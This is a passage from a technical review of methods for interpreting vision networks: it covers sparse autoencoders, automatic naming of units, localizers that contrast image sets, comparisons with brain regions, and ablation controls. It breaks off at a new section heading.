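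The user can also choose what the groups should preserve. Factorizing the activations preserves what the network detected, while factorizing the gradients preserves how small changes in the activations would affect the output. Either way, grouping loses detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them, and a single ear group would hide those differences.

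The main limitation for selecting units is that each photograph needs its own groups. Olah and colleagues warn that groups made for one photograph would not work well on another, so a group that explains the wheels in one picture can't be treated as a list of the network's wheel units.

### Why polysemantic units undermine a selection

Scoring units one at a time assumes that each unit has one meaning, but polysemantic units have several. For example, one filter responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents concepts as combinations of units and uses each unit in more than one combination.

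Suppose a layer has three units and represents three concepts by pairs of them.

| Concept shown | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Phone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruler | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the three concepts are equally common, units 1 and 2 each have a precision of 50% for wheels. A strict cut-off rejects both, so the layer appears to have no wheel detector. If the cut-off is low enough to accept both, a group that counts as active whenever either unit fires will also respond to phones and rulers, and its precision for wheels falls to a third. The weighted sum in the last column separates wheels from phones and rulers perfectly. Four units form six different pairs, so a layer can represent more concepts than it has units, provided that few of those concepts occur in the same place.

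Clustering and factorization can both find such combinations, but K-means assigns each position to only one cluster, and the groups Olah and colleagues found by factorization apply to only one photograph. A sparse autoencoder can find several features in each image and learns them from a whole collection of images.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations v, turns them into a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild v from that list:

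$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{dec}^{\top} f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each image's activations from a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example above, a feature that computes unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 would equal 2 for a wheel and 0 for a phone or a ruler. If its row in W_dec is ½, ½ and 0, it restores the wheel's activations exactly. That row also shows which units make up the feature.

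In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to represent an image and its matching text with similar lists of numbers. Their main versions replace the penalty with a limit of 20 active features. One of them, the Matryoshka autoencoder, must also rebuild the activations from only the first few features, then from increasingly large sets, up to all of them.

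One score measures how focused a feature is by comparing all pairs of images in a large collection. DINOv2, a separate vision network, measures how similar the two images in each pair are, and pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature count for more. When the images that activate a feature most strongly all show koalas, the feature scores 0.9. In a survey of 71 people and 1,000 questions, participants chose between two sets of images, and their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

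The best original unit scored 0.01 in each of the five places tested in CLIP. In autoencoders with as many features as the layer had values, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and the Matryoshka version scored higher. In autoencoders 64 times as wide, the best feature scored 1.00. Comparing only the best features favours wide autoencoders because they have far more candidates, but that can't explain the gain at equal width.

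Part of that gain may still come from the score, which rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. If an original unit has middling values on most images, almost every pair of images gets some weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of random images, even if the unit's strongest images all show parrots. A sparse feature avoids this problem because it is zero on most images.

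The score may also underrate features that respond to parts. DINOv2 compares whole images, so a feature that fires on the wheels of cars, prams and bicycles could score lower than one that fires only on cars, although both respond to a single concept. Pach and colleagues' examples of focused features, such as koalas, parrots and hockey, are objects and scenes that typically dominate a photograph, so the evidence for sparse features that correspond to parts is weaker.

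Features selected from an autoencoder also need to be tested by training it again and checking whether the second run has features that fire on the same images. Training starts from random weights, so the second run might split a wheel feature into car wheels and bicycle wheels, or merge it with a feature for roads. High scores in both runs wouldn't show that the features recur, because different sets of features can be equally focused.

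### Matching units to words

Clusters, groups and sparse features still need names. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name units without any labelled images. The method is now a standard baseline, and newer ones have overtaken it on several tests. It has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image in a collection with every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. A rescaling turns the results into p(t|x), the probability that word t is the right one for image x.
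2. The program runs the same images through the network and averages the unit's activation map, which leaves one number per image.
3. The program ranks the images by that number and picks the word that best fits those at the top.

For the third step, each of the 100 most activating images receives a weight w(x), which falls from 0.998 for the first to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have a weight of 0. The score of word t for a unit is

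$$\mathrm{sim}(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + w(x)\,(p(t|x)-1)\big) - \log p(t)$$

An image with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum. With a weight of 0.97, a single image that lacks the concept can reduce the word's probability to 3% at worst, whereas with a weight of 1 it would rule the word out. A few odd images near the end of the ranking therefore have a limited effect on the score. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of many other units in the layer.

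Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit's correct name is the class it predicts. Given the list of class names, the method named 95.0% of the units correctly, compared with 15.9% for a simple similarity between activations and CLIP's values. For a scene-trained ResNet-18, it named 58% of the units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, counting only the 267 scene classes that Broden contains. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

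Final-layer units are an easy case because training gave each of them a single meaning. For hidden-layer units, crowdworkers saw only the ten images that activated each unit most, and rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average, against 2.61 for words chosen at random. Oikarinen and Weng also looked further down the ranking. The names mostly fit the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% had little to do with them.

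### Proposing and testing names in a loop

Choosing names from a fixed word list rules out any name that isn't on it, so *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest new names and tests them on generated images. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five from classes that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, the language model uses the names and scores so far to propose another name. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them is the name's score. After the last round, the language model also proposes a more general name based on the top three, and the program returns the name with the highest score.

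For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower but may describe the unit's range better. Across all the networks, the language model supplied the winning name for 25% of units.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used two main tests. The first, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture of the concept activates the unit more than an unrelated image does, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the correlation between the unit's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's estimates of how well the name fits each photograph. The table shows the results for 100 units in each of two ResNet-50 networks.

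| Method | AUC, trained on objects | AUC, trained on scenes | Correlation, trained on objects | Correlation, trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.066 | 0.057 |

LINE has a built-in advantage on AUC because it keeps the name whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and AUC then scores that name on pictures from the same generator. When LINE used a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation uses only real photographs, and on that measure Describe-and-Dissect did better on the scene-trained network. All the correlations are very low, so even a name with an AUC of 0.97 explains little of what a unit does across ordinary photographs.

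The loop can also fail when none of the starting names, which come from ImageNet, is close enough to the right concept, as happened for a unit that responds to graduation clothes. For a polysemantic unit, the loop may refine a name for only one of its meanings, though the list of rejected names can reveal some of the others.

Free naming also makes units harder to group. LINE named one unit "hen" where other methods chose "chicken". If one chicken unit were named "hen" and another "chicken", grouping by identical names would separate them. Someone has to decide which names to merge, for instance by using a hierarchy like WordNet.

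### Subtracting what similar images share

A unit's top images often show several things together. If cats often sit in cartons, a carton unit's top images will include many cats, and a program may name the unit "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each top image with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. A cat in a carton might be paired with a cat on a sofa.

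Let u be CLIP's list of numbers for the top image and n the list for its counterpart, both scaled to length 1. The method subtracts from u the part that points in the same direction as n:

$$v = u - \gamma\,(u\cdot n)\,n$$

The setting γ controls how much of the overlap between a top image and its counterpart the program removes. Suppose one direction represents cartons and another, perpendicular to it, represents cats. A top image with values of 0.6 for carton and 0.8 for cat would be named "cat". If its counterpart is purely cat, full subtraction (γ = 1) leaves 0.6 and 0, so the name becomes "carton". The program does this subtraction for 30 pairs, adds up the results with more weight on stronger activations, and picks the closest word.

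Bouanani and colleagues tested the names on generated pictures, measuring each unit's mean activation as a percentage of its highest activation on the original photographs. They used 200 units or sparse features from each of four models. The two autoencoders were trained on the same layer of CLIP and differ only in how they keep the number of active features small. One allows at most 64, and the other uses a penalty.

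| Model | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | Contrastive Semantic Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| Autoencoder with a limit | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 34.7 |

SemanticLens is the same kind of method without the subtraction, so comparing it with the last column gives the most direct evidence that the counterparts help. The gap is only about two points for ResNet-101, roughly the standard error of each score, but the improvement over all the units together is statistically significant. Linear Explanations correlated better with SigLIP's estimates across real photographs, at 0.276 against 0.242. Subtraction seems to find names for things that activate a unit strongly, while fitting the whole range of activations gives names that better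 describe the unit's ordinary behaviour.

In the table, features from the sparse autoencoder with a limit respond far more strongly to pictures of their names than features from the one with a penalty, which do no better than the ResNet units. Whether sparse features are easier to name than ordinary units therefore depends on how the autoencoder was trained. The comparison with the ResNets is loose because the autoencoders' features come from a different network.

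The other methods named one feature "spider" or "garden spider", and subtraction changed the name to "spider web". One of the images that activate the feature most strongly shows a web with no spider, which supports the change. But subtraction can also remove the concept itself. The counterparts for an elephant feature were other animals in the same landscape, so the method subtracted most of what makes an elephant an animal and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

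Bouanani and colleagues also use counterparts to generate candidate names. For 200 sparse features, they showed a vision-language model the activating images and their counterparts, and asked what the activating images shared that the counterparts lacked. The model's 600 suggestions contained an average of 529 distinct names, compared with 390 when it saw only the activating images. More specific names make it less likely that unrelated units are grouped together, but they also spread related units across more names.

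### What pooling an activation map removes

These naming methods reduce a unit's response to one number per image, usually the mean of its activation map. This step, called pooling, discards the location of the response. For example, three units might each produce a map of 100 positions for a photograph of a street.

| Unit | Positions where it fires | Activation there | Mean of the map | Maximum |
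|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Car | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Street | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The maps are very different, but their means are the same. If all the streets in the collection have cars on them and all the cars have visible wheels, busier photographs raise all three means, so the three units may rank the photographs in the same order. CLIP-Dissect's score depends on the network only through these rankings, so if they match, the method must give all three units the same name, perhaps "traffic". A group formed from that name would mix units for a part, an object and a scene.

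Labelled pixels would make the units easy to tell apart. If the wheels in the photograph cover exactly the four positions where the wheel unit fires, and the cars cover 20 positions including those four, the unit's IoU is 1 for "wheel" and 4/20, or 0.2, for "car". Using the maximum instead of the mean would preserve the height of the peak, but not its position.

Oikarinen and Weng say their method's main limitation is that it ignores where in an image a unit is active. In an early layer, it labelled one unit "zebra" that probably detects stripes and another "underwater" that probably detects blue, and it missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. When they applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's objects, many of the clearest names were places, such as kitchens and highways. The method uses one number per image for each unit's activation, which, like a label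 for the whole image, can't show whether a "kitchen" unit responds to the room or to the stove.

Counterpart images can restore some of the lost distinction between wheels and cars. For the wheel unit, the most similar photograph with a weak response might show a car whose wheels are behind a wall, and subtracting it would leave the wheels. If the collection has no such photograph, the most similar one may show an empty road, and subtracting that would leave both the car and its wheels.

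Describe-and-Dissect crops each image to the area where the unit fires. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that this cropping explains the method's poor AUC results, because a crop can be hard to recognise without its surroundings, which leads to vague names such as "various perched creatures".

Some sparse features have no map because their autoencoder was trained on CLIP's extra position, which summarises the whole image. Pach and colleagues trained their autoencoders this way for their main comparison, as did Bouanani and colleagues for their test of candidate names. In Bouanani and colleagues' comparison of naming methods, however, the two autoencoders work on every patch and the averaging happens only afterwards, so each feature still has a map. As with convolutional units, a researcher can look at these maps again before accepting a group, or compare them with outlines from a segmentation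 model, as La Rosa and Gilpin do.

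## Selecting units by contrasting two sets of images

A localizer selects units by comparing their responses to images with and without a chosen concept. Because the concept is chosen first, this method needs no list of candidate names, unlike the naming methods, which start with a unit and search for a word that fits it. Neuroscientists developed localizers for brain scans, where they identify regions such as the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to objects, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds more to scenes. Much of the work on networks therefore concerns faces, but the same method can select units for scenes and objects.

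### From two sets of images to a group

Suppose a researcher wants the scene units of a layer. She collects photographs of scenes and of single objects, sets half of each aside, and records every unit's response to the rest. For one unit, let m be its mean response to a set, s² the variance of its responses and n the number of images, with S for scenes and O for objects. Two common scores are

$$d' = \frac{m_S - m_O}{\sqrt{(s_S^2 + s_O^2)/2}}, \qquad t = \frac{m_S - m_O}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_O^2/n_O}}$$

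The first, d-prime, compares the difference between the means with the typical spread of responses within a set. The t-value compares it with the uncertainty of the difference, which shrinks as the number of images grows. If both sets have n images, t equals d′ times √(n/2). Here are two made-up units:

| Unit | Responses to four scenes | Responses to four objects | Difference of means | d′ | t |
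|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 3.67 | 5.20 |
| B | 2, 4, 10, 12 | 0, 1, 6, 9 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

On average, both units respond more to scenes than to objects by the same amount, but only unit A responds more to every scene than to any object. With 400 images per set and the same spread, unit B would still have a d′ of 0.67, but its t-value would rise to 9.4. A high t-value can therefore result from a strong preference or just from a large number of images.

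The researcher then keeps either a fixed share of the units, such as the top 1% or 10%, or all the units whose difference is statistically significant. Finally, she measures the selected units' responses to the images she set aside.

### Why a top percentage always returns a group

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and none of them prefers scenes. With 100 images per set, the t-values will scatter around zero by chance, mostly between −2 and 2. The top ten units (1%) will have an average t-value of about 2.7 and an average d′ of about 0.38. The same ten units will have an average d′ of about zero on the images set aside. The selection images alone can't show whether the layer has scene units, because the rule returns ten units either way.

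A significance threshold can return an empty group, but at p < 0.05, about 25 of the 1,000 units would appear to prefer scenes by chance. Researchers often use a stricter threshold that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected units that passed by chance.

Neither a strict threshold nor a test on held-out images helps if the two sets also differ in something besides their subject. If all the scene photographs are brighter than the object photographs, a unit that responds to brightness will pass both tests when the held-out images come from the same collections. Ruling out brightness as the explanation requires a different kind of image.

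### Arranging units on a sheet

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied localizers to Topo-Omni in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They built Topo-Omni from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes video, sound and text, by giving each unit a fixed position on a flat sheet. Neurons with similar responses tend to lie close together in the brain, and the researchers wanted to see whether training for this property alone would produce brain-like regions.

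A trainable matrix inserted after each layer converts the layer's activations into values on the sheet, and a second matrix converts them back. The conversion is almost a copy at first, but training can mix the activations, so a unit on the sheet is strictly a direction in the layer's activation space.

Training then rewards neighbouring units for responding alike. For each pair of units i and j in a small area of the sheet, the program computes r_ij, the correlation between their responses across the training videos. It also computes how close together they lie,

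$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_\infty}$$

where s_i is a unit's position and the double bars stand for the horizontal or the vertical distance, whichever is larger. Adjacent units have a closeness of 0.5, and units four steps apart have one of 0.2. The spatial loss is

$$L_{spatial} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\{r_{ij}\}, \{p_{ij}\})\big)$$

The loss is 0 if similarity rises perfectly with closeness and 1 if it falls perfectly. At each training step, the program averages this loss over 100 areas, multiplies the average by 20 and adds it to an ordinary training loss. The ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce the captions that the unmodified model wrote for 4,364 videos, which keeps it close to its original behaviour. Neither loss uses category labels or brain data.

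### What the localizers found in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the videos from an existing brain-scanning localizer. They selected units using some runs and measured responses on the others, and they restricted the visual contrasts to the part of the sheet that processes images. They then compared each group's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the matching brain region in six people. The last two columns give the correlation between the two sets of responses and its p-value.

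| Contrast | Units | d′ | Correlation with the human region | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | 339 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| Scenes against objects | 353 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.077 |
| Body parts against objects | 309 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Written words against objects | 261 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.063 |
| Objects against written words | 301 | 0.14 | 0.89 | < 0.001 |

All five groups significantly preferred their own category, but the preferences were weak. If responses to both sets of videos follow bell curves with equal spread, a d′ of 0.36 means a random face video activates the unit more than a random other video about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure is about 56% for scenes and 54% for objects. The significance tests look much stronger, with a t-value of 27.4 for faces, because they treat the 339 units as independent. The spatial loss trains neighbouring units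 to respond alike, so the units are not independent and the tests probably overstate the evidence.

The object group also depends heavily on its comparison set. Its units were selected for responding more to objects than to written words, but they responded strongly to bodies as well. Comparing objects with scenes instead could have selected different units.

The match with human profiles was significant for faces and objects but fell just short of significance for scenes and words. When AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated the rank order of the responses instead of their values, the match remained significant for objects but not for faces. The comparison has little statistical power because it uses only ten stimulus conditions, only five of them visual.

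To find out what the spatial loss contributed, the researchers trained the same model on the same data without it. The localizers selected groups of similar size and strength in both models, and the groups' profiles matched the human ones about equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.49 without the loss and 0.51 with it. The only difference was that the selected units formed large patches in the model trained with the loss, instead of being scattered across the sheet. A researcher who only wants a list of scene units therefore gains little from the spatial loss.

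The study also shows how the two selection rules differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a group of 598 units, with a d′ of 0.15, for a contrast designed to find units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs. But when they mapped significant units across the whole sheet, none passed p < 0.001 for this contrast, so they relaxed the threshold to 0.05.

### Driving and suppressing the selected units

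AlKhamissi and colleagues then changed the activations of the selected units to see whether the model's answers would change. For each category c, they computed the difference between the units' average activations a on that category and on all the others,

$$v_c = \bar a_c - \bar a_{\text{other}}$$

and added λv_c to the activations while the model processed a stimulus. A positive λ drives the units towards their usual response to the category, and a negative λ suppresses them by pushing them the other way.

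When the researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the image-processing part, the model almost completely stopped recognising faces as faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects lowered its accuracy on faces only modestly. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units towards "face", the model reported a face for nearly every stimulus.

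Driving the body, scene and object units had much weaker effects. The model may rely less on those units, or it may spread these categories over more units. The method may also contribute, because v_c, as AlKhamissi and colleagues describe it, is a plain difference between averages, so a category with a small difference is also driven weakly.

The results show that the face units can control the model's answer, but not that the model needs them to recognise faces. Besides removing the units' contribution, suppression adds a signal that points away from faces, which may have the same effect on later layers as evidence that no face is present. Setting the units to zero is a different test and can give a different result.

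### Category units without category labels

Topo-Omni's image processing comes from a model trained on a huge amount of captioned material, so language may have shaped its face and scene units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's photographs without any labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. The network processes two altered versions of a photograph, for instance with different crops and colours, and learns to give both the same output while keeping parts of the output from duplicating each other. In effect, it learns to tell each photograph from all the others.

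Prince and colleagues' localizer used 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. A face unit had to respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds separately, after false discovery rate correction. This rule is much stricter than a single contrast, and it means no unit can belong to two groups. In the convolutional layers, they counted every position on an activation map as a separate unit, so a group can include a filter at the centre of the image and leave out the same filter at the edge.

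Every layer contained units for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and deeper layers had more of these units, with stronger preferences. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units belonged to one of the four groups. The groups also kept their preferences on 400 colour images from a different collection. This check was important because the "objects" in the original localizer were all cars and guitars, so a selected unit might have preferred faces to cars and guitars but not to objects in general. A simpler rule, which required the mean response to one category to be at least twice the mean response to each of the others, selected units with very similar average responses.

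Prince and colleagues then set all the units in a group to zero, across all seven layers where negative values are replaced with zero. To measure the effect, they trained a simple classifier on the network's output to identify ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Before any units were switched off, the classifier's top five guesses included the right category for 61.5% of photographs.

Half of the test photographs were used to find the ten categories whose accuracy fell most when each group was switched off, and the other half to measure the change in accuracy. Switching off the face units lowered accuracy on the ten categories they affected most by 53.2 percentage points, while switching off the scene units raised accuracy on those same categories by 2.4 points. Switching off random groups of the same size produced no such differences between categories. Across all 1,000 categories, the more strongly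 a category normally activated a group, the more its accuracy tended to fall when that group was switched off, with an average correlation of −0.57.

Each group clearly has its own function, but that function is broader than the category used to select the group. ImageNet has no category for human faces, and the face units mattered most for recognizing several breeds of dog and things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The scene units mattered for some places and for large objects. The word units mattered for padlocks, wallets and insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNet contains little writing, or because thin-lined shapes such as insects and letters share features.

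### When faces and objects get separate units

A unit that helps to detect a face may be useless for telling two people apart. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested whether face and object recognition separate within a network because the separation improves performance on both. They trained networks on faces, objects, or both.

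MIT reports that networks trained on objects did poorly on faces and vice versa, while networks trained on both developed separate systems for the two. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* says the early stages were shared and the final stages were dedicated to faces, although nothing in the design favoured this split. In a talk listed on World Wide, a member of the team reported that networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated the two tasks less. Faces therefore seem to need features that object recognition does not provide, whereas cars can share more of the network's existing features.

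The units a localizer selects depend on how the network was trained. In a network trained to recognize both faces and objects, a contrast between faces and objects may pick out units that identify people. In a network trained on ImageNet alone, the same contrast selects units that separate faces from other things but may carry little information about identity. Training only on faces doesn't make units more like the brain's face regions. Prince and colleagues used units to predict how strongly the human fusiform face area responds to photographs. Face units from their network trained without labels reached a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to tell people apart.

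### Face units in networks that have learned nothing

The localizer can find face units even in an untrained network. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled AlexNet's weights, compared the responses of its last convolutional layer to faces and to 15 non-face classes, and found some units that were selective for faces. In a fuller study, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found such units in networks with random initial weights and reported that they share many characteristics with face-selective neurons in monkeys. The units also allowed the untrained network to detect faces. Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that face selectivity can arise without visual experience.

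A random network can do this because each of its filters responds to some arbitrary pattern of light and dark. With thousands of units, some will respond to patterns that are more common in one set of images than in the other. Faces in a localizer are usually about the same size and in about the same place, so they have a lot in common.

Prince and colleagues tested this explanation by applying their localizer to an untrained AlexNet. It selected 14.6% of the units in the first fully connected layer, with an average t-value of 6.6. After training, it selected 35.7%, with an average t-value of 13.4. With 288 images per set, a t-value of 6.6 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55, which is higher than the held-out value for faces in Topo-Omni. But the untrained network's units did not keep their preferences on the colour images.

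The two findings are compatible. An untrained network can separate one collection of faces from one collection of objects, and Baek and colleagues may be right that this gives a young visual system a start. But a group that loses its preference when the images change from greyscale to colour does not correspond to faces in the sense that matters here. A high t-value doesn't rule out such a loss, and neither does testing on held-out images from the same collection.

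### What "category-selective" means

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain regions found by localizers represent categories, and most of the arguments apply equally to units. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, accept that the contrasts are reliable but object to the conclusion that the regions represent categories. A localizer compares only a few kinds of image. If a region's responses to a thousand things vary smoothly from strong to weak, and the researcher compares only faces, which are near the top of that range, with tools, which are near the bottom, the result will look like a sharp division.

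Ritchie and colleagues illustrate this with scans of three people who viewed pictures of 720 kinds of object. In a face-selective region, nine concepts related to faces produced a much higher average response than nine ordinary objects. But when they ranked all 720 by response, the responses fell gradually, with no gap between faces and everything else. They argue that such regions represent information useful for a kind of behaviour, such as social interaction or navigation, and that this information spans categories. For example, a runner avoiding a dog on a lead needs information about an animal, an object and a path at once.

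The argument about sampling applies fully to a network that only classifies photographs, though the argument about behaviour applies poorly. The sampling problem resembles the one with top images, which also show only one end of a unit's range. But a group can still be meaningful when its responses are graded. In Prince and colleagues' experiments, switching off a group also caused graded damage, but different groups affected very different categories. "Scene-selective" is therefore a reasonable name for units that matter more for scenes than for most other things, as long as nobody takes it to mean that they respond only to scenes.

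Another objection is that scenes, faces and objects differ in many ways besides their category. Faces are round and rooms have straight edges. Scenes fill the whole image and usually contain many things. Any of these differences could explain why a unit passes the localizer.

### Control images for rival explanations

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) tested many of these explanations in eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. They selected units that responded more to faces than to both objects and scenes, or more to scenes than to both faces and objects, with p < 0.001 for each comparison. They then checked the groups on two other localizer collections, one in colour and one in black and white with scrambled backgrounds. In the trained networks, only groups from the last of the four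 stages tested passed this check. About 3.6% of the units in that stage were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective. Groups from an untrained network failed the check.

They showed the networks 5,152 images in 40 conditions and scanned 32 people viewing the same conditions. Each control changes one property and keeps others as constant as possible. The table lists the most informative controls.

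| Rival explanation | Control images | Result in the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round or straight outlines | Round and angular objects, matched for real-world size | Face units preferred round objects and scene units angular ones |
| Local patterns typical of animals or large objects | Versions scrambled until people could not recognise them | Face units still preferred the animals, and scene units the large objects |
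| How much of the image the content fills | The same kinds of content at a third of the width and height | Preferences survived, but size mattered more than category for scene units in five networks |
| Wall and floor surfaces, regardless of layout | Empty rooms, and the same surfaces rearranged | Scene units preferred the intact rooms |
| The presence of several objects | Empty rooms, and four pieces of furniture on a plain background | Three networks preferred the rooms, four the furniture, and one neither |
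| Skin or fur instead of the shape of a face | Objects that happen to look like faces, and similar objects that don't | Face units preferred the objects that look like faces |
| The same | Line drawings of cartoon faces, and ordinary objects | One network preferred the cartoon faces and four the objects |

The rooms and the accidental faces are the most useful controls because they keep the material almost the same and change only the arrangement. Skin, hair or colour can't easily explain why the face units prefer objects that look like faces, and walls and floors alone can't easily explain why the scene units prefer intact rooms. The results for outlines and scrambled patterns show that simpler features also contribute. A curved object will probably activate the face units somewhat even if it looks nothing like a face, but these results don't mean that the groups only detect curves or corners.

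The human face and scene regions had most of the same preferences as the units. Across all 40 conditions, the average correlation between the responses of the units and the brain region was 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. It fell to 0.59 and 0.83 without images of the preferred category, so the resemblance also extends to images that the units respond to less. But the human face region responded more strongly to cartoon faces than to objects, and the human scene region responded more strongly to an empty room than to a set of furniture, while the networks didn't consistently show either preference.

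Janini and Cichy suggest that the training photographs may explain the furniture result. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, about a third showed a place a person could walk through, but only 0.2% showed an empty room. The localizer may also contribute, because scene photographs usually contain many objects, while the comparison photographs showed objects without a scene around them. The localizer can therefore easily select a unit that responds to several objects at once as a scene unit. Adding pictures of grouped furniture to the comparison set would exclude such units from the scene group.

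## Switching groups of units off and on

Control images can narrow down what a group of units responds to, but they can't show whether the network uses that response. A unit may fire on every bed in a collection while the later layers give its signal almost no weight. To find out, researchers change the units' values while the network processes an image and see how the output changes. Switching units off, known as ablation, tests whether the network needs the group, while switching them on by forcing high values tests whether the group can produce an effect.

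### What to put in a unit's place

To ablate a convolutional unit, researchers overwrite its activation map and run the later layers as usual, without retraining. They usually set the map to zero, but they can also use the unit's mean activation over many images or, in a method called resampling, its activation on another image chosen at random.

Suppose that, across ten photographs, a bed unit has a value of 5 on the two that show a bed and 0 on the other eight, so its mean is 1.

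| Replacement | Photograph of a bed (normally 5) | Photograph of a street (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0 in eight draws out of ten, 5 in two | 0 in eight draws out of ten, 5 in two |

Setting the unit to zero removes the bed signal and leaves street images unchanged. Setting it to its mean adds a weak bed signal to every street image. Resampling uses only values that the unit actually takes, but it adds a full-strength bed signal to a fifth of the street images. Zero is therefore the least disruptive choice for a unit that is usually inactive. For a unit whose values stay around 7, zero would be an abnormal input to the later layers, so the mean or a resampled value would be safer.

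In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to compare two ways of switching off a unit: setting its activation to zero or to its mean. Using the mean did more damage, so they used zero in their other experiments. The damage from an ablation thus depends partly on the replacement value, and it is risky to compare figures from studies that used different values.

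### Why a random group is the right comparison

Removing 20 of a layer's 512 units disturbs all the later layers, so accuracy on kitchens may fall even if those units are unrelated to kitchens. Removing 20 random units instead shows how much of the fall comes from the disturbance alone.

In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to list the core concepts of each scene, such as bed and nightstand for a bedroom. They called a unit positive for a scene if it mostly matched core concepts and negative if it mostly matched others. In a ResNet-18, setting positive units to zero lowered accuracy, and setting negative units to zero raised it by about 1.3%. But their procedure tests positive units on photographs that the network had classified correctly, where accuracy can only fall, and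 negative units on photographs that it had misclassified, where accuracy can only rise. Setting random units to zero would probably have changed accuracy in the same directions, so the results mean little without knowing the size of those changes.

Comparing the selected units with an equal number of random ones isn't always enough, because the random units may be inactive on the photographs in question, and zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing. A stricter control uses random units that are about as active as the selected ones.

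### The units behind a ski resort

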